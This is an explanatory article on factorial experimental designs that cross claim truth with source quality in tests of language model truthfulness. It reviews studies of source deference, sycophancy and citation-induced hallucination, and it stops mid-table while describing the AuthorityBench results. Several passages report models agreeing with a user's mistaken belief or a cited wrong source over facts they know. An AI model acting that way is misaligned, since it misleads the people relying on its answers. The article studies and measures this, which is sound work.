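# Factorial designs for separating claim content from source cues in tests of language model truthfulness

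## What does an ordinary truthfulness score leave mixed together?

A factorial design is an experiment that varies two or more things separately and observes every combination of them. Researchers have begun to use such designs to study large language models, the text-predicting programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to find out how much a model's judgment that a statement is true depends on the statement itself, and how much on the words that attribute it to someone.

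For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. Replacing "lower" with "higher" makes the claim false. Starting each version with either "According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica" or "According to an anonymous forum post" gives four prompts. Suppose two very crude models judge each prompt. The content model judges the physics correctly and ignores the attribution. The source model ignores the physics, accepting any claim attributed to an encyclopedia and rejecting any claim attributed to a forum.

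| Prompt | Content model answers | Source model answers |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, encyclopedia | true | true |
| True claim, forum post | true | false |
| False claim, encyclopedia | false | true |
| False claim, forum post | false | false |

The content model judges only the claim, while the source model accepts any claim from the encyclopedia and rejects any claim from the forum. Both would get a perfect score on a test that contained only true encyclopedia claims and false forum claims. If the test also included false encyclopedia claims and true forum claims, with all four combinations equally common, the content model would still score 100 percent, but the source model would score 50 because it would get both added combinations wrong.

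In experimental design, a factor is a variable that the experimenter sets, its levels are the values it takes, and a cell is one combination of levels. The boiling-water example has two factors with two levels each, so it has four cells. One factor is claim veracity, which is whether the statement is true or false regardless of its source. The other is the reliability of the source, which the experimenter can convey to the model only through a source cue. A source cue is any wording in the prompt that attributes the claim to someone, such as a full journal citation or "an expert said".

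No real model is as simple as either of these two. The same model may have learned the boiling point of water so well that a forum post doesn't change its answer, but the population of some small town so weakly that any cited source determines its answer. The quantity of interest is how much the model relies on a claim's content and how much on its source, which an ordinary test score does not measure.

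### What the accuracy figure averages over

A truthfulness benchmark is a fixed set of questions or statements with known correct answers. Researchers give each item to a model and report the share of replies that are correct. One well-known benchmark, TruthfulQA, uses questions built around common misconceptions. HaluEval, released a year later, covers question answering, dialogue and summarisation. As Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) point out in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, both score the factual correctness of replies, but neither examines how signals of authority in the prompt affect them. Items without a source cue can show whether a model answers correctly, which is enough for many purposes, but not whether it would abandon a correct answer if the prompt cited a source against it.

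When items do carry sources, the single score averages over them, as well as over true and false claims, easy and hard subjects, and different wordings. A model that knows four out of five facts could score 80 percent, but so could the source model in the table if four out of five items pair a true claim with a good source or a false claim with a bad one.

Some benchmarks base their answer keys on the judgments of particular sources. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) uses FactCheckQA, a question set built from fact-checking articles, to measure a model's tendency to side with trusted publishers under uncertainty or controversy. As Google's PaLM 2 increased in size, its performance rose from near-random to as much as 80 percent balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the answer classes). The larger model may know more about the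 world or may have absorbed more of what fact-checkers publish, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a benchmark of media literacy, deliberately ties the correct answer even more closely to the source. It gives a model two documents about an invented subject, such as a government agency. A page in the style of Britannica puts the agency's annual budget at $11 billion, and a fan-fiction story puts it at $9.5 billion. Because the agency has no real budget to check, the benchmark simply counts the encyclopedia's figure as correct, so accuracy and preference for the better source are the same measurement. That is reasonable for a test of media literacy, but a high score doesn't show what the model would do if the encyclopedia had the figure wrong.

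A test can also mix claim content with source cues by accident. Studies routinely report accuracy above 98 percent for programs that classify news articles in one popular collection as real or fake. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined what these programs had learned. The collection pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from a single newswire, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The newswire's name appears in 99.2 percent of the genuine articles and in 0.04 percent of the others. When Verma removed the name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles, the main performance measure (F1, whose maximum is 1) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the classifiers could still recognise the newswire's house style. When he tested the trained classifiers on a separate collection of short fact-checked claims, their ability to rank false claims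 above true ones dropped almost to chance.

Verma writes each document as a pair, d = (s, c), where s is the publisher's signature and c is the content that bears on truth. If s predicts the label and is easier to pick up than c, a program trained for accuracy will use s, and its score on the same collection won't show this. Verma trained and tested his classifiers on one collection, unlike the case of an assistant answering a question, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over. An assistant's truthfulness score still doesn't show whether it relied on the source or the content.

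### Why following sources usually pays

Language models learn from text in which a statement's source is correlated with its truth, though less closely than in Verma's news collection. Web text contains contradictory statements from publishers of uneven reliability, and nobody has labelled the true ones. But editors correct errors in encyclopedias much more often than anyone corrects them on anonymous message boards. A statement's source is therefore evidence of whether it will agree with the rest of the text the model has to predict.

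Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed on a small scale that a model can learn which source is reliable from its training. They further trained a small open model, Pythia, on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Separate statements linked the aliases to people, for instance by saying that a certain alias stood for Cleopatra. Each statement opened with one of two meaningless strings of letters, standing in for two sources. Statements under one string always agreed with the questions and answers, while statements under the other never did. The model was then trained on statements about new aliases, without any questions to check them against. Afterwards it answered questions better about the new aliases that the reliable string had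 introduced. Because the strings had no meaning, only their track record could have made the difference. The effect was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with fresh aliases and strings.

One variant of the experiment closely resembles the boiling-water table. The researchers sometimes put the reliable string before wrong statements and the unreliable string before right ones, and varied how often they did so. When these exceptions were rare, the model absorbed wrong statements from the good source more than right statements from the bad source, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong statements. Ordinary training had therefore produced a fair approximation of the source model.

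*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar result with named sources. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and further examples in the training data matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. The trained model gave the answers of the more reliable outlet.

These datasets are small and artificial, and the evidence from training on ordinary web text is more indirect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent gains from putting each document's web address before its text, for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the address helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *MAPLE* (2026) finds a modest, consistent benefit from keeping source information in news text, and notes that developers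 lose the outlet's identity when they reduce their collections to plain text. Both results concern whether a source predicts content, which is weaker than predicting truth, because a satirical site's content can be very predictable and still false. Predicting content is still enough to explain why a model would learn to respond to source names.

Source deference means changing an answer toward the position that the prompt attributes to a named source. The term applies whether or not the change is justified. A model that defers to a good encyclopedia, for example, will usually move toward the truth.

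### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is a related behaviour with a much larger literature. For example, a sycophantic model might agree with a user who writes that 18 − 12 = 5. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates this from genuine agreement, in which the model echoes a user who is right. As *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) observes, experiments on sycophancy typically vary a signal from the user and check whether the model's judgement follows it. An experiment on source deference instead keeps the user neutral and varies a third party.

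Researchers don't all use "sycophancy" the same way. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), for instance, includes cases where a model accepts a wrong claim from an authority quoted in the prompt. But sycophancy and deference to a quoted source may have different causes. The standard explanation of sycophancy is that developers train models on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. That doesn't directly explain why a model would defer to a quoted encyclopedia, which doesn't rate its answers.

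Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the two behaviours directly. They gave eight models trivia questions with a wrong answer credited either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure", keeping the question and wrong answer the same in both conditions. With the source note, seven of the models gave wrong answers to 45 to 88 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The user's endorsement had a smaller effect in most models. The two effects were about equal in OLMo-2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers in either condition.

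Kumar and Chopra then intervened on the open models' internal activations. A cue in the prompt shifts these activations in a characteristic direction, which researchers can subtract while the model runs. In Qwen3.5, subtracting the direction for source cues cut agreement with wrong sources by about 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by about 17. Subtracting the direction for user cues cut agreement with users by about 42 points and with sources by about 11. They conclude that agreeing with wrong sources and agreeing with wrong users need separate tests.

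*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) seems at first to support the opposite view. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that deference to users is one case of a general habit of revising answers in light of whatever the prompt contains. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the models followed the user's mistaken belief about as often as before, which counts against the simple explanation that models defer to please the user. When they disabled a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Across models, the two tendencies rose and fell together. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's 27 percent of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 percent.

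The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Kumar and Chopra's two directions were nearly parallel (cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99). The researchers suggest that each direction mostly reflects a shared response to any endorsement, with a small part specific to the speaker, but they haven't isolated the shared part. If they are right, Shapira and colleagues mostly disturbed what the behaviours share, while Kumar and Chopra's comparison brought out the speaker-specific part. Either way, a sycophancy score is a poor measure of source deference, because in most of the models in both studies a credible source moved answers more than a user did. A low score can also come from a model that rarely changes its answers, even wrong ones. In half of the cases behind the Claude figures, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

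### The experiment of 1951

The method comes from research on people. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each topic had an affirmative and a negative version, which drew on essentially the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. Each version appeared under either a source that students trusted or one they didn't, which gave four combinations per topic. The sources for the submarine articles were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students called trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent called trustworthy.

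Among the 61 students who attended every session, the net share of opinions that moved toward the article's conclusion was 23.0 percent under trusted names and 6.6 percent under distrusted ones. The texts were identical, so the difference must come from the names. The students learned almost the same amount either way, answering 84.0 percent of factual quiz questions correctly after trusted sources and 81.5 percent after distrusted ones. The effect on opinion varied widely between articles. One produced a net shift of 36 points when credited to Oppenheimer and zero when credited to *Pravda*, while an article on the future of cinemas produced a slightly larger shift under a gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's. Later work, including Chaiken (1980), explored whether people rely on simple rules about the source instead of working through the message.

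Hovland and Weiss measured only the difference between trusted and distrusted sources, so they couldn't tell whether trusted names had added persuasion or distrusted names had reduced it. They wrote that researchers would need a neutral baseline to find out. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) applied the method to language models and included this baseline. Four models made 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The statements either had no named author or were credited to another model or to a person of a stated nationality. The models agreed closely when no author was named, but their agreement broke down when one was.

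Researchers can measure agreement between judges, or a change of opinion, without knowing which claims are true. The 1951 articles came in affirmative and negative versions rather than true and false ones, and some recent experiments on language models also don't vary whether the content is true. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) set equally plausible statements about fictional people and places against each other, so that a model could use only the source to choose between them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) crosses the outlet shown on a news page with the quality of the article's sourcing, but both versions of the article contain the same facts. These designs can measure how much a source's name changes a model's responses. The content factor must include both true and false claims to test whether the name leads the model away from a true answer it would otherwise have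 given.

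## How does crossing claim truth with source quality separate their effects?

A crossed experiment with two levels of each factor produces four numbers, one for each cell. Each number is usually the acceptance rate, the share of claims in that cell that the model treats as true, whether or not they are. This table shows invented rates for a model that responds to both the claim and the source.

| | Reliable source | Unreliable source |
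|---|---|---|
| True claim | 95% | 75% |
| False claim | 50% | 10% |

A factor's main effect is the change in the outcome when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of the other factor. A reliable source raises acceptance by 20 percentage points for true claims and by 40 for false ones, so the main effect of source quality is 30 points. Acceptance is 45 points higher for true claims than for false ones when the source is reliable and 65 points higher when it is unreliable, so the main effect of claim truth is 55 points.

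The interaction is how much the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other. Here it is 20 points, whether we compare the two source effects (20 and 40) or the two truth effects (45 and 65). We can therefore say either that the source has a larger effect on the model when the claim is false, or that the model separates true from false claims less well when the source is reliable.

### The linear model

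Researchers usually put these comparisons into one equation:

acceptance = μ + αC + βS + γCS

C is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and S is +1 for a reliable source and −1 for an unreliable one. Their product CS is +1 when the two agree (a true claim with a reliable source, or a false claim with an unreliable one) and −1 when they conflict. Each of the four combinations of C and S has its own equation.

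| Cell | C | S | CS | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, reliable (TR) | +1 | +1 | +1 | μ + α + β + γ |
| True, unreliable (TU) | +1 | −1 | −1 | μ + α − β − γ |
| False, reliable (FR) | −1 | +1 | −1 | μ − α + β − γ |
| False, unreliable (FU) | −1 | −1 | +1 | μ − α − β + γ |

Adding the two rows for true claims and subtracting the two for false claims cancels μ, β and γ, which leaves 4α. The same trick with the signs of the other columns isolates the other coefficients. For the invented model:

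- μ = (TR + TU + FR + FU) / 4 = 0.575
- α = (TR + TU − FR − FU) / 4 = 0.275
- β = (TR − TU + FR − FU) / 4 = 0.15
- γ = (TR − TU − FR + FU) / 4 = −0.05

Statisticians call the last three expressions contrasts, meaning weighted sums of cell means whose weights add up to zero. All four cells enter every contrast, so each prompt helps to measure both factors, and the researcher doesn't need separate experiments for truth and source. Medical researchers use the design for the same reason. *Sharpening randomization-based causal inference for 2^2 factorial designs with binary outcomes* (Lu, 2017) gives the example of the Physicians' Health Study, which randomly assigned more than ten thousand people to aspirin or a placebo and, independently, to beta-carotene or a placebo. Several of its outcomes were yes-or-no events, like acceptance of a claim, and for these the cell means in the contrasts are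 proportions.

Published coefficients are easy to misread, because researchers scale them differently. In the equation above, α is half the main effect of truth (0.275 against 55 points), since C moves by two units when a false claim becomes a true one, and γ is a quarter of the 20-point interaction. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define the same contrasts for any number of two-level factors, but for two factors they divide by 2 instead of 4, so all their effects are twice as large. (Their 2×2 example also prints the wrong signs for the interaction. Their own rule, which is to multiply the columns of the two main effects, gives the signs used here.)

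Coding the levels as 0 and 1 can cause a more serious misreading. The coefficient of S then describes the source effect only where C is 0, that is, among false claims. For the invented model it would be 0.40, while β is 0.15, even though the data are the same. In *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a university lecture, Rocke (2026) recommends −1 and +1 for most purposes because that coding centres the estimates on the middle of the design. He acknowledges that 0 and 1 make it easier to read the effect of one factor at a fixed level of the other.

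Four coefficients can reproduce any four cell means exactly, so the equation is just another way to write the table. Using it doesn't require assuming that a language model adds up evidence this way. A researcher who drops γ, however, is assuming that the source matters equally for true and false claims.

*Brand-as-Memory* reports real data of this form, though its content factor is how well an article documents its facts, not whether they are true. The researchers showed a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images of news pages and asked whether each was a credible news source. They measured the log-odds of "yes", which are positive when the model favours "yes". For the four trusted outlets, the averages were 4.87 with a well-sourced article and 1.58 with a poorly sourced one. For the four distrusted outlets, they were −1.00 and −4.21. The contrasts are 2.92 for the outlet, 1.62 for the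 sourcing and only 0.02 for the interaction.

Good sourcing therefore helped trusted and distrusted outlets by nearly the same amount. A distrusted outlet with a well-sourced article still scored below zero because the gap between the outlets was so large, not because the model ignored the sourcing of outlets it distrusted. (The near-zero interaction holds for log-odds, and need not hold for percentages.)

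The researchers conclude that source outweighs content by a factor of about 1.8. That ratio depends on the outlets and article versions they chose. *The New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* differ greatly in reputation, while the two versions of each article had the same facts and differed only in how they attributed them. A smaller contrast between outlets, or a larger one between articles, would have given a smaller ratio. The trusted outlets also always appeared in a broadsheet layout and the distrusted ones in a tabloid layout, so the outlet coefficient includes any effect of the layout.

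An interaction can also be large enough to make a main effect misleading. In one experiment, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) crossed two speakers, a scientist and a spiritual leader, with two kinds of meaningless statement. When the statements used New Age language, the spiritual leader got the higher credibility ratings in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. The spiritual leader got low ratings when the statements used the vocabulary of physics, while the scientist's ratings changed little between the two kinds. The speaker's average effect across both kinds of statement would therefore not describe its effect on either kind. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not which statements produce it.

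### One hundred prompts, balanced and unbalanced

The equation also shows how an unbalanced test goes wrong. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and reliable sources mostly accompany true claims, as they do in ordinary text. Reliable sources accompany 45 of the 50 true claims but only 5 of the 50 false ones, and the remaining claims have unreliable sources.

Two models take the test. The source follower, like the source model in the boiling-water example, judges each claim only by its source. It gets 90 claims right, which are the 45 true claims with reliable sources and the 45 false claims with unreliable ones, and it gets the other 10 wrong. The content judge ignores sources and judges 80 percent of claims correctly in every cell, so it gets 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80 right. In a balanced design, which has the same number of prompts in every cell, the content judge scores higher than the source follower.

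| | 45, 5, 5 and 45 prompts | 25 prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Source follower | 90% | 50% |
| Content judge | 80% | 80% |

The correlation between C and S accounts for the difference. Half of the claims in this test are true and half of the sources are reliable, so both variables average zero. Their correlation is therefore the average of the product CS, which is +1 for 90 of the prompts and −1 for the other 10, giving (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. With 25 prompts per cell, the product is +1 for 50 prompts and −1 for 50, so the correlation is zero.

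Now suppose that an analyst compares true claims with false ones and ignores the sources. Among the 50 true claims, S averages (45 − 5) / 50 = +0.8. Among the 50 false claims it averages −0.8. Putting these averages into the equation gives an acceptance rate of μ + α + 0.8β + 0.8γ for true claims and μ − α − 0.8β + 0.8γ for false ones. The truth coefficient that the analyst sees is half the difference:

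apparent truth effect = α + 0.8β

This is omitted-variable bias. The analyst leaves out the source and so attributes 80 percent of its effect to truth. The source follower, with α = 0 and β = 0.5, has an apparent truth effect of 0.4, while the content judge, with α = 0.3 and β = 0, has an apparent truth effect of 0.3. The source follower therefore appears to judge the claims better, even though their truth has no effect on its answers.

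Accuracy has the same flaw. When half the claims are true, accuracy is 0.5 plus the apparent truth effect, which reproduces the 90 and 80 percent in the table. If half of the sources are reliable as well, then for any correlation r:

accuracy = 0.5 + α + rβ

Balancing the design sets r to zero, which removes β from the score. With r at −0.8, where most true claims come from bad sources, the source follower would score 10 percent. One accuracy figure can't separate α from β, but two tests with different values of r can, because their scores differ by β times the difference in r. In a world where sources and truth correlate at 0.8, the source follower would be right 90 percent of the time, but that score wouldn't be evidence of knowledge about the claims.

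An analyst who does record the source can often correct for imbalance. As long as every cell contains some prompts, the four cell means still give α, β and γ without bias. But two of those means come from only five prompts each. If the answers are equally noisy in all cells, the variance of the estimated α is 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 times that of a balanced test of the same size, so it would take about 280 prompts with this correlation to match 100 balanced ones.

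No analysis can separate the two effects if the conflicting cells are empty. If only true claims with reliable sources and false claims with unreliable ones remain, C and S have the same value for every item. The difference between the two cells then gives only the sum α + β, so a model with α = 0.4 and β = 0 gives the same result as one with α = 0 and β = 0.4. The collection of real and fake news that Verma examined came close to this, since nearly every genuine article named the newswire and almost no fake one did.

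In a balanced design, all three columns are uncorrelated. The product of C and S is CS, which has two +1 cells and two −1 cells and so sums to zero. The product of C and CS is S, and the product of S and CS is C, both of which also sum to zero. Statisticians call such a design orthogonal. According to the documentation for JMP, a statistical software package, removing one effect from the analysis of an orthogonal design leaves the estimates of the others unchanged. Leaving out the source would therefore not change the estimate of α.

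### Which claim gets which source

Balance removes the correlation between truth and source quality, but source quality can still be correlated with something else, such as topic. Suppose a test has 25 prompts in every cell, but all the claims with reliable sources are about science and all the claims with unreliable sources are about celebrities. The model ignores sources and accepts 90 percent of the science claims and 60 percent of the celebrity claims. The contrast for β would show a source effect of 30 points, even though the difference comes from the topic.

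The researcher could also balance the topics, length and difficulty of the claims, but nobody can list everything that might matter. Random assignment deals with the unlisted differences. If a random draw decides which source each claim gets, science claims are as likely to get an unreliable source as celebrity claims are, and the same is true of claims with some property that nobody has thought of. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that under complete randomisation the estimated effects are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true effects on average over all possible draws. Any single draw may still be lopsided, for example by giving the reliable sources most of the easy claims, and this risk is larger in a small test.

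If a researcher presents every claim under every source, the claims under reliable sources are the same as the claims under unreliable ones. Fifty claims and two sources, for example, make 100 prompts. The two groups of prompts then can't differ in topic, length, difficulty or any other property of the claims, known or unknown. The source names and wordings do differ, so the researcher still has to choose them carefully.

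People make poor subjects for this version of the design because someone who has read a claim attributed to one source will recognise it when it is attributed to another. Dasgupta and colleagues build their method around a similar restriction. Each unit in an experiment, such as a patient or a plot of land, has a potential outcome for every combination of treatments, but researchers can observe only one. A language model retains no memory of earlier prompts in a new conversation, so researchers can observe its answer to the same claim in every condition. The model may still answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the source changed it.

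Presenting each claim with every source also lets researchers count the answers that change, even when the changes cancel out in the average. Lu gives an invented data set of 16 units with yes-or-no outcomes in which the second factor has an average effect close to zero (about −0.03), yet affects nine of the units, with effects ranging from −1 to +1. Similarly, a source could lead a model to accept some claims it would otherwise reject and reject an equal number it would otherwise accept. A researcher who gave each claim only one source would see no average effect and might conclude that the model ignored sources.

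A researcher can attach any source to a claim but can't choose whether that claim is true. The closest substitute is to write matched pairs of true and false statements, such as the two about boiling water, and treat the underlying fact as the unit. Many tests instead use existing collections of true and false statements. In those tests, α measures the effect of truth together with everything else that distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, even if the researcher assigns sources at random.

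### What the no-source baseline adds

Suppose a model accepts 80 percent of claims attributed to a reliable source and 50 percent of those attributed to an unreliable one. The contrast for β correctly gives a difference of 30 points but, as in the 1951 experiment, it doesn't show how much either source changed the acceptance rate. Measuring that requires the no-source baseline, the acceptance rate for the same claims without attribution.

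| Acceptance with no source | What the sources did |
|---|---|
| 40% | Both raised acceptance, the reliable one by more |
| 50% | The reliable source raised it, and the unreliable one had no effect |
| 80% | The unreliable source lowered it, and the reliable one had no effect |
| 90% | Both lowered acceptance, the unreliable one by more |

The model in the first row accepts claims more often when any source is named, while the model in the last row accepts them less often. If R, U and N are the acceptance rates with a reliable source, an unreliable source and no source, the effect of having a source is (R + U) / 2 − N, and the effect of its quality is R − U. In the last row, having a source lowers acceptance by 25 points on average, but acceptance is 30 points higher with a reliable source than with an unreliable one. A test that compared only a reliable source with no source would combine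 the two effects and report a loss of 10 points, which could wrongly suggest that a source's reliability makes the model less likely to accept a claim.

The no-source baseline must include both true and false claims, so a 2×2 design grows to six cells. Its prompts must otherwise match those in the other cells as closely as possible. Deleting "According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica" removes the source, but also shortens the prompt and changes how the sentence begins. *Brand-as-Memory* handled this with two controls, a page without a masthead and a page with an invented outlet's masthead. Comparing the two shows the effect of having a masthead, and comparing the invented outlet with a real one shows the effect of the real outlet's identity.

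Germani and Spitale used a similar pair of controls. Their four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) first wrote 4,800 statements, 50 per model on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. One condition named no author. The others credited the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Because each model rated the same statements in every condition, differences between the statements can't explain differences between the conditions.

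The two effects need separating because having an author changed the ratings much less than the author's described nationality did. Crediting a statement to an unspecified language model changed the average rating by less than one point out of 100 for each of the four raters, and o3-mini's average rose. Crediting it to a person from China lowered the average for all four. The drop from the no-author ratings was largest for Deepseek Reasoner, at 6.18 points overall and 24.43 points on international politics. However, average ratings without an author were mostly above 90, which left little room for any attribution to raise them.

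The effect also depended heavily on the topic. The researchers saw no bias against Chinese authors for statements about the environment, and Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese author. The experiment could detect these interactions between source and topic because every attribution appeared with every topic.

### What incomplete designs cannot show

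Germani and Spitale's experiment has no truth factor. They had asked the models for the right position to hold on each topic, so the statements are mostly opinions, and nobody sorted them into true and false. The experiment therefore measures differences between sources, averaged over whatever mixture of claims the statements contain, and can't give α or γ. Deepseek Reasoner rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the Chinese government's official position. This is strong evidence that the attribution changed the rating, but not that the model moved away from the truth, because the experiment has no standard of truth to compare the ratings with.

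Holding content constant has a similar limit. Schuster and colleagues use equally plausible statements, which isolates source preference, but only in cases where the content gives the model no basis for choosing. Testing whether that preference would persist against a fact the model has learned requires more than one level of content, because it depends on the interaction between source and content.

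Other experiments use claims that are all true or all false. If all the claims are false, comparing reliable with unreliable sources gives FR − FU, which equals 2(β − γ). For the invented model at the start of this section, that is 40 points, although the main effect of the source is 30 and its effect on true claims is 20. More data from the same design won't help, because estimating γ requires both true and false claims.

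The best-known case is FalseCite, a set of about 82,000 false claims that Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. Around 47,000 came from FEVER, a collection of labelled claims on general subjects, and 35,000 came from wrong answers to science questions in SciQ. Each claim appeared without a citation, with a randomly chosen one, and with one that a text-matching program chose to fit the subject. For instance, "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998" became "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998". A stronger model, GPT-4.1, then judged whether each reply contained a hallucination, meaning fluent but false output. The table gives the percentage of replies marked as hallucinated.

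| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.45 | 77.91 | 70.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.56 | 53.28 | 45.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.97 | 63.62 | 61.00 |

Citations raised the hallucination rate in all three models, and by far the most in GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest rate without them. The claims were the same in every column, so differences in the claims can't explain the increase. But a reply can count as a hallucination even when the model rejects the claim. In one example, GPT-4o-mini was given the false claim that water falling from the sky is called erosion, with a citation to the World Health Organization, and replied that the correct word is precipitation or rain. The researchers call this correction valid in their caption but still present the example as a hallucination, because the model made up what the cited sources said. Models have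 far less opportunity to make that kind of error when the prompt has no citation, so some of the increase may come from invented attributions rather than belief in the claim.

The judge, GPT-4.1, is another weak point. It was right 75.2 percent of the time on a standard test of spotting hallucinations, and it could not look up sources. Mao and colleagues report that it passed one false claim because the citation sounded plausible, and that it still marked replies as hallucinated when the citation was completely implausible. Such errors would inflate the rates for random citations relative to matched ones. They may partly explain why an ill-fitting source appears to mislead all three models more than a fitting one does. They are much less likely to explain the jump of about 37 points in GPT-4o-mini between no citation and a matched one.

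FalseCite also can't measure the effect of source quality, because nearly all of the 29 organisations it cites are reputable, including *The Lancet*, Reuters and the University of Oxford. The researchers call the citations deceptive because the organisations, though real, never made the claims. Without unreliable sources for comparison, the experiment measures the effect of adding a respectable name. Random or matched pairing varies only how well that name suits the subject.

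The absence of true claims matters most for interpreting the result. Two hypothetical models might both accept 24 percent of false claims without a citation and 64 percent with one, roughly as GPT-4o-mini would if every hallucination counted as an acceptance.

| | True claims accepted, uncited → cited | False claims accepted, uncited → cited | Accuracy with equal numbers of each, uncited → cited |
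|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% → 95% | 24% → 64% | 65.5% → 65.5% |
| Model B | 95% → 55% | 24% → 64% | 85.5% → 45.5% |

Suppose a citation makes Model A more likely to accept any claim, true or false, and its accuracy doesn't change. In Model B, a citation raises acceptance of false claims and lowers acceptance of true ones, so that the model accepts more false claims than true ones. FalseCite would give both models the same scores. Telling them apart requires testing true claims with and without citations. Khurana and colleagues added these tests when they crossed true and false claims with real and fabricated citations.

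## What did AuthorityBench, a benchmark that crosses claims with citations, find?

Khurana and colleagues called their benchmark AuthorityBench. It gives a language model true and false claims, attaches a citation to each, and counts how often the replies contain errors. Some citations refer to real publications and others to publications that the researchers made up. The design therefore crosses claim veracity with source veracity, which is whether a named source is what it appears to be. For a citation, that means whether the cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. A real article on crop yields supports nothing about heart surgery. (Yao (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, used the same name for a different benchmark, which tests how well models recognise authoritative sources when they retrieve documents.)

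### Building 220,564 prompts

The 110,282 claims come from four existing datasets. FEVER supplied 22,924 statements on general knowledge. The other three datasets consist of multiple-choice questions: SciQ on science (27,358 claims), MedMCQA on medicine (30,000) and CaseHOLD on law (30,000). From these, Khurana and colleagues made true claims by joining a question to its correct answer and false claims by joining it to a wrong answer.

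Each citation gives an author, a venue (usually a journal) and a year. The researchers fabricated citations by combining surnames from a list sorted by country, venues from a set of 480, and years from 1980 onward. They took most of the venues from published journal rankings, so a fabricated citation typically refers to a nonexistent article in a real journal. They sorted the venues into four tiers of prestige. The real citations come from datasets of scientific and medical papers and from the court cases in CaseHOLD. FEVER has no such references, so the researchers paired its claims with real citations from the other three subjects.

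In every condition, half of the citations come from the claim's own subject and half from another subject. Forty templates in seven formats set the citation's position and wording. For example, the citation might open the sentence ("According to ..."), close it or appear as a footnote.

Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini, answered the whole set. Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts, which the researchers used to compare all seven. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged every reply. It was given the correct label for the claim and decided only whether the reply contained a hallucination. As a check, two people labelled 1,500 replies, and the researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The error rate is the share of replies, excluding refusals, that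 the judge marked as hallucinated. Refusals made up less than 2 percent of replies.

### What stays the same when the citation changes

Each of the 110,282 claims seems to appear once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, so that whether the citation is real varies within a claim. This would give 220,564 cited prompts, which fits the researchers' description of four cited conditions with about 55,000 prompts each. Each claim also appears without a citation, which would add another 110,282 prompts for the baseline.

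Because source veracity varies within each claim, differences between claims cannot explain the citation effects. They could still affect comparisons of true claims with false ones, since those comparisons are between different claims. Each multiple-choice question apparently supplied both a true claim and a false one, which makes the comparisons closer, but some wrong answers may still be easier to recognise as wrong than others. The FEVER statements have no matched partners.

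Sampling 15,000 prompts weakens the protection somewhat. The researchers preserved the proportions of each condition, subject and template, but they don't report keeping all versions of a claim together. If all 15,000 prompts have citations, each condition has about 3,750, and the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

### Errors on true claims

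Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models. The table gives percentages from the sample of 15,000, except for the reported rise, which is in percentage points.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Reported rise | False claim, no citation |
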